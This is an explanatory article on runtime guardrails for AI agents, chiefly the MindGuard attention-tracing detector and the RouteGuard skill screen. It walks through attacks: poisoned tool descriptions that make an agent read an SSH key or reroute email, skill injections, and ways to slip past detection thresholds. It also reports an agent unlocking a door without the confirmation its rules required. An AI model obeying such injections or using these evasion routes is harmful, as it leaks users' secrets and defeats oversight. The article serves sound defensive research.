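# Runtime guardrails for tool-using AI agents: reading internal signals and checking each tool call

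## How agents are poisoned and where a check can sit

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks with tools, which are functions that read files, send email, query databases or run commands. To use a tool, the agent issues a tool call (or invocation), a request to run a named tool with given arguments. Agents also read a lot of text as they work, much of it written by strangers. Language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from information in that text, so an attacker who inserts a sentence into it can sometimes redirect the agent. A runtime guardrail is a check that runs while the agent is working and can allow, pause or block its next action.

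Researchers have published many of these guardrails since 2025, mostly as preprints. Some read the model's internal signals while it decides what to do, and others compare the finished tool call with what the user asked for. The stage at which a guardrail checks the agent's work determines what it can catch.

### One step, from request to result

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model joined to ordinary software, with a memory, a set of tools and an outside environment that the tools read or change. The programmer of a conventional application fixes most of the order of operations in advance, whereas an agent's model can choose the next operation based on whatever is in its context, the text it is working from at that moment.

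Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools hosted on servers. The application that runs the model, such as a coding assistant, is called the host, and it can connect to many servers. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a user has connected two servers. One is legitimate and offers file tools, including one that creates a directory and one that reads a file. The other belongs to an attacker and offers an ordinary-looking utility. The user asks the agent to create a directory.

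By then the host has already queried both servers for what they offer and put the replies into the model's context. Under the July 2026 revision of the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool's definition contains a name, a plain-language explanation and a schema of the arguments the tool accepts, plus some optional fields. The tool's provider writes the name, explanation and parameters, which together make up the tool description. The host adds the user's request to the same context. The model then writes a tool call, the host sends it to the server that offers the tool, and the server runs it. The result goes back into the context, and the model either makes another call or answers the user.

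In a clean run, the model calls the directory tool and the run ends. In the poisoned run, the description of the attacker's utility contains an extra sentence saying that the model must read the user's SSH key (a secret file that lets its holder log in to other machines) before creating a directory. The model has this sentence in its context next to the request, and it calls the legitimate file-reading tool with the key's path as the argument. The key is now in the context, and a later tool call can send it off the machine.

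### Where the tampering gets in

Tool poisoning means hiding malicious instructions in a tool description, as in the SSH example. The security company Invariant Labs named the attack in its *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025). In its first demonstration, the description of a tool for adding two numbers contained instructions to read a configuration file and an SSH key and pass their contents through the tool's spare text parameter. The agent called the poisoned tool in that demonstration, but did not need to in the second, where the adding tool's description contained a rule that all email must go to the attacker's address. The coding assistant Cursor followed this rule when using a trusted email tool from another server, even when the user had named a different recipient.

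This works because the host loads every tool description before the model chooses a tool, so a poisoned one can influence any call the model writes, including calls to other servers' tools. The attacker also benefits from not having its own tool called. Wang and colleagues point out that a malicious server typically lacks permission for high-risk operations, whereas the legitimate file server has it, and a log of the session will list only trusted tools. They distinguish two forms of the attack. In one, the model calls a tool unrelated to the request, as with the SSH key. In the other, which is harder to spot, it calls the right tool with a wrong argument, as with the email address.

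Approving a server once is not enough, because the standard lets its tool list change over time. Invariant Labs described a "rug pull" in which the provider rewrites a tool's description after the user has accepted it. Vetting each server separately can also miss risks, because users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. Model Context Protocol (2026) noted in a March blog post that the risk then depends on the whole session rather than on any one server.

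Attackers can also poison an agent through tool results. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, rather than in text the user types. If the agent in the example opened a project's notes to find where the directory should go, those notes could contain the same sentence about the SSH key. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a case in academic publishing in which authors hid requests for a positive review in their manuscripts to sway reviewers who had delegated the review to a language model.

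The tool's own code can also be malicious. In this case, the description is accurate and the model's call is correct, but the function that makes the directory also copies the key. Kim and colleagues classify both malicious code and bad descriptions as tool poisoning, although malicious code, unlike a bad description, leaves no sign in the model's context.

Finally, an attacker may have altered the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. This can plant a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. A backdoored model could create directories correctly for months and read the key only when a request contains some odd phrase. Kim and colleagues class both this attack and tampering with an agent's stored memory among the most severe threats but also the less practical ones, since the attacker needs access to the inside of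 the agent.

### Why a skill is harder to screen than a web page

A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a type of task. The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, it puts only the skill's name and short description into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. It reads the main file, SKILL.md, when the skill seems relevant to the task, and opens any further files as needed. Anyone can write a skill, and public marketplaces distribute them in large numbers.

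Skill poisoning means hiding malicious instructions in a skill's text. A filter can look for instructions on a web page about file systems, such as one telling an agent to read a key, because they don't belong there. But a skill is made up of instructions, and Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, concluded that defences that detect instructions in data cannot apply. They added a line to a published skill for editing presentations, telling the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script uploaded the file to an outside address.

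Whether such a line is malicious can depend on facts that are not in the skill. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of policies. Under a policy that approves backups to a central server, the agent should obey the backup line, but under one that forbids transfers to unapproved destinations, obeying the same line is a security failure. A filter that checks only the wording cannot get both cases right. The benchmark has 202 pairings of an injected instruction with a task, across 23 skills, and attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time against the leading models of early 2026.

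A skill's short description enters the agent's context on installation, as a tool description does, so text placed there can influence the agent even if it never opens the skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) observes that a reviewer who studies the body and skims the header, where the description sits, neglects the more consequential part. The same paper cites a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, about one in eight, referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. A scan at installation can find such a reference but can't detect later changes to the source's content.

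Some of the harm involves no attacker. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 402 skills from a public marketplace on ordinary requests and found that 120 broke safety rules in their own specifications. One smart-home skill had a rule to confirm before unlocking a door, but the agent unlocked it without asking. A search for malicious text would miss this failure.

### Four positions for a check

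A check can examine the exact wording of incoming text, such as tool descriptions, skills, web pages and other results, before it can do damage. In the SSH example, the offending sentence is plainly visible at this point. However, this check cannot show how the model will interpret the text. Etteib and colleagues envisioned a monitor for skills that must decide in under a second using only the skill's own files, with no record of the author's reputation or of a trial run.

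A check can also read internal signals while the model is deciding. Wang and colleagues argue that an outside observer who sees a request followed by a call to the file reader cannot tell from that sequence alone whether the call came from the user's wishes or from a poisoned description. Signals inside the model may show which text the call drew on, but to read them the defender must run the model or be its provider.

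A third place for a check is after the model has written a tool call and before the call runs. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes the host as the last programmable control point before a tool runs, because it holds the tool definitions, the intended action and the state of the system. A request-conditioned check uses this information to judge a single call against the user's request and what has happened so far. A call that reads an SSH key looks wrong when the task is to make a directory. An altered email recipient looks wrong only if the check compares it with the address the user gave, and a call to a tool that contains malicious code looks normal.

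The MCP standard recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but this check can fail in practice. Invariant Labs found that Cursor's confirmation window hid the full arguments from the user, including the SSH key that the call was about to send out. In the 2025 presentation attack, the user had chosen "don't ask again" for Python commands, and that approval usually covered the upload as well.

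The last place for a check is around the tool itself, where a sandbox or network rule monitors or restricts what the code does. This can reveal that a directory tool also opens a key file. When Schmotz and colleagues moved their 2025 attack to Claude's web interface, a network rule blocked the upload because it allowed outgoing traffic only to package managers. They then had the model put a password from the slides into a link for the user to click, which the rule did not cover. A tool on somebody else's server is even harder to check, since the host has access only to what the tool returns.

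Several systems place checks at these positions. MindGuard traces a call to the text behind it, and RouteGuard screens a skill before it runs. Other detectors read a guard model's hidden states or look for backdoors. STARS scores each call against the user's request, while Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and MELON use a second model run to judge each call.

### Attention and hidden states

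A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, many small components called attention heads, arranged in layers, assign a weight to every earlier token. These weights, called attention, add up to 1 for each head and show how strongly the new token draws on each earlier one. A detector can measure how strongly the model draws on a whole passage by averaging the weights over heads and layers, then summing them over the passage's tokens. If the model is writing the path of the SSH key and a large share of the weight falls on the description of a utility that nobody has called, something is probably wrong. Wang and colleagues treat the link between attention and tool choice as an empirical correlation and do not claim that the weights fully explain a decision.

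This signal is less clear in skills, because the model's attention is divided among all their lines. Etteib and colleagues had a small model read each skill, then ranked the passages by how much attention they received. The planted passage ranked first in only 19% of the 21 malicious skills in their test set, but it was in the top ten in 95%. Attention therefore narrows the search in skills, but a second model has to read the shortlisted passages.

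A hidden state is the vector of numbers that the model holds for a token at a given layer. It encodes what the model has computed so far about that token in its context. A probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors, and it can learn to separate harmless cases from attacks. A probe prompt, by contrast, is a fixed question given to the model so that a detector can read its internal signals while it prepares an answer.

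### Counting hits and false alarms

Etteib and colleagues tested their detector on 141 skills, of which 21 were malicious. Keep those totals and suppose that some detector sorted the skills like this (the split is invented):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Harmless skills | 6 | 114 | 120 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 18 of 21, or 86%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 6 of 120, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks: 18 of 24, or 75%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

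F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.80

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose how high it must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. In *RouteGuard*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) aim for the fewest misses under a fixed cap on false alarms. Etteib and colleagues used three thresholds. One gave the best F1, one kept false positives to 5% or less, and a strict one was set to give no false alarms in calibration. The strict threshold was for scanning marketplaces, where a person had to review every alarm.

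Precision and F1 also depend on how common attacks are in the test set. If the same invented detector scanned a marketplace of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, it would still catch about 86 of those, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless skills, and its precision would drop from 75% to about 15%. This is one reason F1 scores from different benchmarks can't be used to rank detectors. It also matters whether the false-positive rate is per skill or per tool call. A 5% rate may be tolerable for a check that runs once per skill, but if it applied to every tool call and the errors were independent, an agent making 50 harmless calls would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm.

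## Tracing a tool call to the text behind it: MindGuard

Wang and colleagues published MindGuard, a runtime guardrail against tool poisoning, in 2025 and revised it in January 2026. Each time the model writes a tool call, MindGuard uses the attention weights to estimate how much each passage in the context contributed to the call. If the description of another tool contributed too much, MindGuard blocks the call before it runs and names that tool as the likely source. Wang and colleagues report that this takes less than a second.

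The idea came from comparing normal calls with poisoned ones. In a normal call, most of the attention goes to the user's request and the description of the called tool. The model needs the request to determine the task and the description to format the call correctly. The other tools' descriptions get very little attention. In the SSH example, the model calls the file reader, whose description gets strong attention as usual. But the description of the attacker's utility, which the model has not called, also gets strong attention, and the user's request to create a directory gets much less than normal.

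### The forerunner: Attention Tracker

*Attention Tracker* (2024) had already used attention to detect prompt injection. It relies on the "distraction effect", in which some attention heads shift away from the original instruction when the data contains an injected one. To find these heads, it first gives the model a trivial instruction, to say a random word, together with short texts, and picks those whose attention clearly separates attacks from normal data.

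*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) describes the score as the public code computes it. The score for each chosen head is the attention from the last token of the prompt to the instruction, divided by that token's attention to the instruction and the data together. If a head puts 0.06 on the instruction and 0.14 on the data, its score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3. The detector averages the scores over the chosen heads and raises an alarm when the average is low.

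This gives one number for the whole prompt, which may show that something has distracted the model, but not which of forty tool descriptions did it. MindGuard scores each description separately, and it measures attention while the model writes the call rather than at the end of the prompt.

### From attention weights to an alarm

MindGuard first uses pattern matching to find the tokens for the request and each tool description in the context, and for the tool name and arguments in the call. For each layer of the model, it has a table of attention weights with a row for every token the model has written and a column for every token in the context.

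It combines these tables into one, weighting the layers by a bell curve centred on the middle of the model. In a 32-layer model with an invented spread of 8 layers, layer 16 would get full weight, layer 24 would get 61% and layer 32 would get 14%. Wang and colleagues favour the middle layers because earlier research links them to meaning and inference, whereas lower layers mostly handle syntax. Attention Tracker selects individual heads, but they chose not to, partly because they would have to select the heads again after any fine-tuning.

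Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, which can obscure the signal. Meaningful tokens, such as those in the path of the SSH key in a poisoned call, may also attract a lot of attention, but it comes mainly from a few related tokens, whereas a sink draws attention evenly from everything the model writes. MindGuard therefore takes the 80 context tokens with the highest total attention and computes how evenly each one's attention is spread, using normalised entropy, which is 1 for a perfectly even spread. It sets a token's weights to zero if the result is above 0.85. For example, suppose the model has written four tokens. A context token that receives 25% of its attention from each of them scores 1, so its weights are set to zero. One that receives 85% from a single token and 5% from each of the others scores about 0.42, so its weights are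 kept.

MindGuard then squares the remaining weights and adds them up for each source, meaning the request or one of the tool descriptions. It divides each sum by the total for all sources, so that the results add up to 1:

weight of a source = sum of its squared attention / sum of squared attention for all sources

Squaring matters because tool descriptions can be long. Suppose a harmless description has 200 tokens that each receive 0.002 of the attention, while a poisoned sentence has 4 tokens that each receive 0.1. A plain sum gives both a score of 0.4. Squaring each value first gives the harmless description a score of 200 × 0.000004 = 0.0008 and the poisoned sentence a score of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, which is 50 times as much.

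Wang and colleagues call the result a decision dependence graph. Its nodes are the request, the tool descriptions and the parts of the call, and each link carries the weight of one source. They modelled it on the program dependence graph, which software analysts use to trace how parts of a program affect one another.

The last step is to compute an anomaly ratio for every tool that the model did not call:

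anomaly ratio = weight of the uncalled tool / (weight of the request + weight of the called tool)

In the SSH example, suppose the utility has a weight of 0.45, the request 0.30 and the file reader 0.25. The utility's ratio is 0.45 / (0.30 + 0.25) = 0.82, so MindGuard would flag this call at a threshold of 0.7 and pass it at 0.9. MindGuard uses a ratio because the weights add up to 1, so a fixed cut-off on the weight itself would mean something different with five tools in the context than with fifty.

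### Why the tool name and the arguments get separate scores

MindGuard computes one set of ratios for the tool name and another for the arguments, because a poisoned description can corrupt either. For the name, it uses all the text the model writes in the call before the arguments, on the theory that this text sums up why the model chose the tool. For the arguments, it uses only their values.

The two are not equally easy to trace. A model usually copies an argument, such as a file path or an email address, straight from the text where it found it, and copying leaves a strong, concentrated attention pattern. The choice of a tool depends on the meaning of many words at once, so the attention is more spread out. The difference is large in the results for Qwen3-8b, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, when it wrote out its reasoning before each call:

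| Threshold | Poisoned calls caught by the name check | Clean calls it flagged | Poisoned calls caught by the argument check | Clean calls it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93.1% | 3.5% | 98.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 75.3% | 0.1% | 95.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.7 | 44.6% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 25.7% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 0.3% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the name check missed more than half of the poisoned calls, while the argument check still caught 92%. The name check needs a lower threshold, so a defender would probably do better to set the two separately. Wang and colleagues ran both checks together at a single threshold and caught 95.1% at 0.5 and 87.4% at 0.9.

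### Tests on MCPTox and other data

The main test data came from *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions built on real MCP servers. Earlier benchmarks put the malicious text in a tool's output instead.

Wang and colleagues inserted each poisoned tool at a random position among the legitimate ones. They labelled a call as poisoned if the model followed the malicious instruction by calling a legitimate tool, and as normal if it ignored the instruction and did what the user wanted. They left out everything else, including malformed calls and calls to the poisoned tool itself. They did this for seven model settings: Qwen3-8b and Qwen3-14b, each with and without written-out reasoning, plus Phi-4 with reasoning, Mistral-7b and Gemma2-9b.

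All the normal calls in this set come from contexts that contain a poisoned description. Most users will have no poisoned tool installed, so MindGuard also builds a clean set from ToolACE, a collection of harmless tool-use conversations, keeping only the first turn of each.

The models fell for the attacks at different rates, so their test sets contain different shares of poisoned calls. Qwen3-8b without reasoning produced 744 normal calls and 68 poisoned ones, while Phi-4 produced 204 normal calls and 676 poisoned ones. The main measure was average precision, which averages a detector's precision over the full range of recall. Random guessing would score about the same as the share of poisoned calls, which is 8% for Qwen3-8b and 77% for Phi-4. MindGuard's 93.4% on Qwen3-8b is therefore more impressive than its 96.8% on Phi-4.

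Over the seven settings, average precision ranged from 81.6% to 98.1% when the normal calls came from poisoned contexts, and from 94.4% to 99.4% when they came from clean ones. The abstract of the paper's first version gave 94% to 99%, which matches the clean range. One reason for the gap is that a malicious description can draw some attention even when the model doesn't follow it. Mistral-7b had the lowest score, 81.6%, but it produced only 87 poisoned calls, so a few mistakes lowered its score a lot.

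When MindGuard detected an attack, it identified the right tool 95.5% to 100% of the time. The host can then remove that tool's description from the context instead of blocking one call after another.

The revised paper added two more test sets, InjecAgent and RAS-Eval. Other researchers had built both for indirect prompt injection, and Wang and colleagues moved the malicious instructions from the tool results into tool descriptions. The scores were high, but some are based on very few poisoned calls: 4 for Gemma2-9b on InjecAgent and 6 for Qwen3-8b without reasoning on RAS-Eval. The RAS-Eval results also seem to contain an error. The paper gives Phi-4 an average precision of 96.8%, the same as its score on MCPTox, but lists no poisoned calls for it, and average precision can't be calculated without positive cases.

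The MindGuard paper also reports tests with parts of the method removed or replaced to see which ones mattered. Without the sink filter, average precision on Qwen3-8b fell by 36%. Removing only the entropy test and keeping the filter's first stage also lowered average precision by 36% on Qwen3-8b without reasoning, but made almost no difference when the model wrote out its reasoning. Replacing the squared sum with a plain sum lowered performance on every model.

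### Comparison with other detectors

On Qwen3-8b without reasoning, MindGuard caught 94.1% of the poisoned calls and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the normal ones. Attention Tracker caught 26.5% and wrongly flagged 38.4%. LLM Guard, which scans for suspicious text, caught 36.8% and wrongly flagged 35.3%. MELON, which runs the model a second time, caught 47.1% and wrongly flagged 4.5%.

Part of this gap comes from how Wang and colleagues defined the task. Every context in MCPTox contains a poisoned description, but a call counts as an attack only if the model obeyed it. A perfect text scanner would therefore flag every context and get a false-positive rate of 100%. That is fair if the goal is to block only calls that have gone wrong, but a user might well want to know about a poisoned tool that the model ignored. Attention Tracker was also at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues ran it at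 its default threshold on a type of attack it was not built for.

Still, in *Think Twice Before You Act*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, other researchers tested several defences against prompt injection on poisoned descriptions of tools that the agent may never choose, and found that the defences transferred poorly.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

About 8% of the labelled calls in the Qwen3-8b test were poisoned. The share would probably be far lower in real use. Suppose an organisation's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are poisoned.

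At a threshold of 0.5, MindGuard caught 97.1% of the poisoned calls on Qwen3-8b with reasoning turned off and flagged 1.5% of the clean ones. At those rates, with 10 poisoned calls and 9,990 clean ones a day, it would catch about 10 attacks and raise about 150 false alarms, so about 6% of its alarms would be real. If MindGuard blocked every flagged call, it would block about 15 legitimate calls for each attack it stopped.

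With the threshold raised to 0.9, MindGuard still caught 91.2% of the poisoned calls, about 9 of the 10, and raised no false alarms in 479 clean cases. That sample is too small to show that the false alarm rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.6%, which would mean 60 false alarms a day, a test of 479 clean cases would still produce no false alarms about 6% of the time.

The results with reasoning switched on suggest this caution is justified. With both checks at 0.9, MindGuard flagged 0.4% of clean calls, about 40 a day, and caught 87.4% of the poisoned ones.

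The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the alarms in this example to be real. Showing that the rate was that low would take roughly 3,000 clean cases with no false alarms. Wang and colleagues collected more than 12,000 clean calls, but used them to test the link between attention and tool choice.

The catch rates are uncertain too. MindGuard caught 66 of 68 poisoned calls (97.1%), but with so few calls, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 90%.

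### Does attention show what caused the call?

The first version of the paper defines a security guarantee that any malicious tool's influence on a call stays below a set limit, and proves that every call that passes MindGuard's check satisfies it. The proof is short because it uses attention weight as the measure of influence. If a call passes, the uncalled tool's weight is by definition less than the threshold times the combined weight of the request and the called tool. The guarantee therefore limits measured attention, and limits actual influence only to the extent that attention reflects it.

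The limit is also quite loose. Since the weights add up to 1, an uncalled tool can pass with a weight of up to threshold / (1 + threshold) if the other uncalled tools have almost none. This is 41% at a threshold of 0.7 and 47% at 0.9.

Researchers have argued for years about whether attention explains what a model does. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention on a range of language tasks. They found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. They also found very different attention patterns that led to the same prediction, which makes it hard to claim that any one of those patterns is the reason for it.

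Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model rather than the attention weights alone. They proposed four tests for recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model. They found that the alternative attention patterns did exist but performed poorly on a simple diagnostic, and concluded that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation.

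*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued instead that researchers who want to know which input tokens mattered most should use input saliency methods, which exist for that purpose. The same argument applies to MindGuard, whose task is to find which part of the input led to a tool call.

Wang and colleagues reply that a correlation is enough for their purpose, and their evidence for the correlation comes from the 12,000 clean calls. For each call, they counted the request and the called tool as the true sources and all other tools as non-sources. A source had a higher attention score than a non-source in at least 98% of comparisons. This is a strong correlation, but they assumed which sources were the true ones and did not delete a description and run the model again to see whether the call changed.

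This is a reasonable position for a detector, which can rely on a correlation without a causal link. But a correlation can fail under conditions that differ from those in which it was measured, as happened with Attention Tracker. "Attention Tracker" reported that the important heads generalise across datasets and attacks. Kawasaki and Lee tested the method on five small models using AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores as more suspicious than a random harmless case, where 0.5 is chance. It averaged 0.97 on a set of short, single-turn injections, but 0.57 on 51 samples from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read long, structured tool results.

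Kawasaki and Lee measured how each head in one of the five models responded to the AgentDojo attacks. About 42% of the heads paid more attention to the user's instruction during an attack, whereas Attention Tracker relies on the opposite pattern. They also trained a new classifier that could use both kinds of head. It reached 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on AgentDojo data, but no more than 0.65 when trained on other data. The sample is small, and MindGuard pools all the heads and measures something different. But Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on requests and tool descriptions, without the long tool results that build up in an agent's context, so it is unclear whether their correlation would hold with such results in the context.

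### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows how MindGuard works could try to write a description that redirects the model without drawing much of its attention. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues argued that this would be hard, but they ran no attack experiment to test it. They reasoned that malicious text can change a call only if it influences the model's decision, and that a model gives weight to text through attention. An attacker might fool a single head, but would have to keep attention to the text negligible in every layer to evade a detector that combines them all.

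The revised version added two experiments on Qwen3-8b with reasoning. The first reworded the malicious instructions by swapping in synonyms, by using a language model's word representations to find replacements, and by deleting forceful phrases such as "IMPORTANT". The paper reports that MindGuard remained effective and that the rewording made the attacks less successful. The second experiment scaled the model's attention to the malicious text. Scaling it up made the attacks succeed more often, and scaling it down made them succeed much less often.

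The scaling experiment is the best evidence in the paper that attention plays a causal role, because changing the attention changed the model's behaviour. But it doesn't show that an attacker can't evade MindGuard. An attacker only needs to keep the ratio below the threshold, which doesn't require making attention negligible, and neither experiment included a search for text that does this.

Two examples in the paper's appendix show how close an attack can come to evading detection without any such search. In one, a poisoned description said that the model must permanently delete an email before marking it as read. The model deleted the email, and the anomaly ratio was 0.51. In the other, a description said to add 25 to the destination's longitude when looking up driving directions. The model complied, and the ratio was only 0.38, probably because the model had to calculate the new value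 instead of copying it. Wang and colleagues point out that both ratios are higher than those of clean calls and that such indirect instructions rarely work. But both attacks would pass at a threshold of 0.7, and the second would also pass at 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 would catch both, but it flagged 8.2% of clean calls when Wang and colleagues ran the two checks together.

An attacker could also spread the instruction over several tools, because MindGuard computes a ratio for each tool separately. If the SSH example had two utilities with a weight of 0.225 each, instead of one with 0.45, each would have a ratio of 0.41 and the call would pass at a threshold of 0.5. A model might not follow an instruction split in two, however, and the MCPTox tests did not cover this case because each context contained only one poisoned tool.

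### Attacks outside MindGuard's scope

MindGuard does not cover calls to the poisoned tool itself, such as the adding tool in Invariant Labs' first demonstration. Wang and colleagues leave those calls to ordinary permission systems. The formula could not detect them anyway, because it counts the called tool's description as a legitimate source. A malicious instruction in that description would therefore lower the anomaly ratio of every other tool.

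Attacks through tool results are also out of scope, because the graph has entries only for the request and the tool descriptions. If a web page contains an instruction to read the key, MindGuard has no source to which it can assign the attention the page receives. The paper suggests adding tool results and stored memory as sources, but does not test this.

MindGuard also does not track an attack over several turns. For example, if the agent has already read the SSH key and now writes an email that contains it, the graph has no entry for the text the model is copying, because the key entered the context as a tool result.

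## Screening a skill before it runs: RouteGuard

MindGuard acts after the model has written a tool call. RouteGuard, a detector (Xiao and colleagues, 2026), acts earlier and judges a skill before the agent follows any of it. It takes the system prompt and the user's request, which it treats as trusted, and the skill's main file, SKILL.md, which it treats as untrusted. It must then predict whether the file contains malicious instructions that would redirect the agent.

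Xiao and colleagues found that wording helps little in screening skills. Words that typically mark an instruction appeared 1.9 times per 100 tokens in harmless skills, compared with 0.6 in the harmless documents of BIPIA, a benchmark of ordinary indirect prompt injection. A screen that looked only at wording missed 79% of the attacks in BIPIA and 95% in one set of poisoned skills. RouteGuard instead uses attention and hidden states to measure how a model reacts to the skill.

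### Attention hijacking

Xiao and colleagues use the term "attention hijacking" to mean that the model's attention shifts from the trusted text towards the malicious part of the skill as it responds. They measured this by comparing poisoned and clean skills on a score that rises as attention concentrates on one section of the file.

The size of the shift depended on where the attacker put the instruction. Poisoning the skill's short description raised the score by 1.31 ± 0.36. Editing a line directly raised it by 0.03 ± 0.09, which may be no shift at all. Position could explain part of this difference, since the description sits at the top of the file. In a separate set of tests, instructions in the first fifth of the file raised the score by 0.58 and those in the last fifth by 0.12, but the overall correlation with position was weak (−0.13).

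Attacks that produced a larger shift also tended to succeed more often. Xiao and colleagues sorted attacks into five bands, from the smallest shift to the largest, and measured how often the output followed the malicious instruction. The rates were 25%, 42%, 67%, 58% and 100%. After rounding, all five are multiples of one twelfth, so each band may have held only 12 attacks. The dip in the fourth band could therefore be a single case, but the rise from the first band to the last is too large to explain that way.

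This doesn't show that the shift in attention causes the model to obey. Wang and colleagues changed the attention in their scaling experiment, and this changed how often the attacks succeeded, but Xiao and colleagues only observed the shift. A forcefully worded instruction might both draw attention and get the model to comply. The raw changes were also tiny. On average, the malicious text's share of attention rose by 0.0014, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trusted text's share fell by 0.0013. A detector has to find this signal among much larger differences between skills.

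### From the skill file to a risk score

RouteGuard first splits SKILL.md into sections. The header, which contains the name and description, is its own section. Headings mark the other boundaries, and RouteGuard cuts very long sections into paragraph-sized pieces.

RouteGuard then gives an unmodified language model the system prompt, the request, the skill and a probe prompt. It uses several probe prompts, and each requires another pass through the model. One asks for a generic answer, and others concern whether to invoke the skill, how to use it safely and the limits of execution. RouteGuard supplies a short fixed text in place of the model's reply and reads the model's internal signals as the model processes that text.

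For each layer, RouteGuard averages the attention heads and adds up how much attention the response pays to each section. MindGuard, by contrast, squares the weights before adding them up and combines the layers into one table. RouteGuard keeps the layers separate and computes a score for each:

attention score = z(strongest section) + z(lead over the next section) − z(entropy)

Here z puts the three quantities on a common scale, and entropy again measures how evenly the attention is spread, this time over the sections. Suppose a harmless skill has four sections, which receive 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04 of the attention in some layer. The strongest section has 0.06, its lead over the next is 0.01, and the normalised entropy is 0.99. If a poisoned description instead receives 0.14 and the other three sections get 0.02 each, the strongest section has 0.14, its lead is 0.12, and the entropy drops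 to 0.68. Both skills receive 0.20 of the attention in total, but all three terms raise the poisoned skill's score.

The score for hidden states follows the same pattern. RouteGuard averages the hidden states of the response into one vector and compares it with a vector for each section and one for the trusted text. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

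gap = similarity(response, section) − similarity(response, trusted text)

If the response has a similarity of 0.62 to the description and 0.55 to the trusted text, the gap is 0.07, so the response is closer to the skill than to the user's request. RouteGuard again puts the largest gap, its lead over the next largest, and the entropy on a common scale, then adds the first two and subtracts the entropy.

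RouteGuard then summarises both sets of scores over all layers and probe prompts. The summaries include the average, the maximum, the change from early to late layers and how consistent the scores are across probe prompts. Two components, the attention expert and the hidden expert, each turn their own summaries into a risk score between 0 and 1. The hidden expert also uses a compressed version of the hidden states.

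The last step takes a weighted average of the two experts' risks. Each expert's weight depends on how well it did on validation data, how far its risk is from 0.5, how consistent it is across the probe prompts and how strong its signals are. For example, suppose the attention expert gives a risk of 0.9, the hidden expert gives 0.4, and the other three factors are equal. The formula multiplies each weight by 0.5 plus twice the risk's distance from 0.5, which is 1.3 for the attention expert and 0.7 for the hidden expert. The attention expert gets 65% of the total weight, so the combined risk is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.725.

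The attention score works best if the poisoned section stands out, but Etteib and colleagues found that the planted passage seldom drew the most attention. Counting suspicious keywords ranked it first in 48% of malicious skills, more than twice as often as attention did. Their result may not apply here, because they used a much smaller model and shorter passages. But Xiao and colleagues also found that the model spread its attention more evenly across skills than across ordinary documents, and that the top section had a smaller lead. RouteGuard can still work, because it only needs the overall attention pattern to differ between poisoned and harmless skills.

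### The test sets and the competing detectors

The main test set came from Skill-Inject, the benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues. Of its 202 cases, 76 come from 30 obvious injections, which an agent should never carry out, and 126 come from 41 contextual ones, such as the backup line. The attacker can add a line to the body of the skill, and in stronger versions of the attack can also supply a script or alter the description.

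Xiao and colleagues turned this material into pairs of clean and poisoned SKILL.md files and left out the scripts. They also built two smaller sets from it. The position set varies how far down the file the malicious line appears. The channel set is for comparing poisoned descriptions with direct line edits.

Two other datasets, MaliciousAgentSkillsBench and Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild, contain real skills, and BIPIA tests ordinary prompt injection. The models were Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, both with open weights, because RouteGuard needs access to attention and hidden states.

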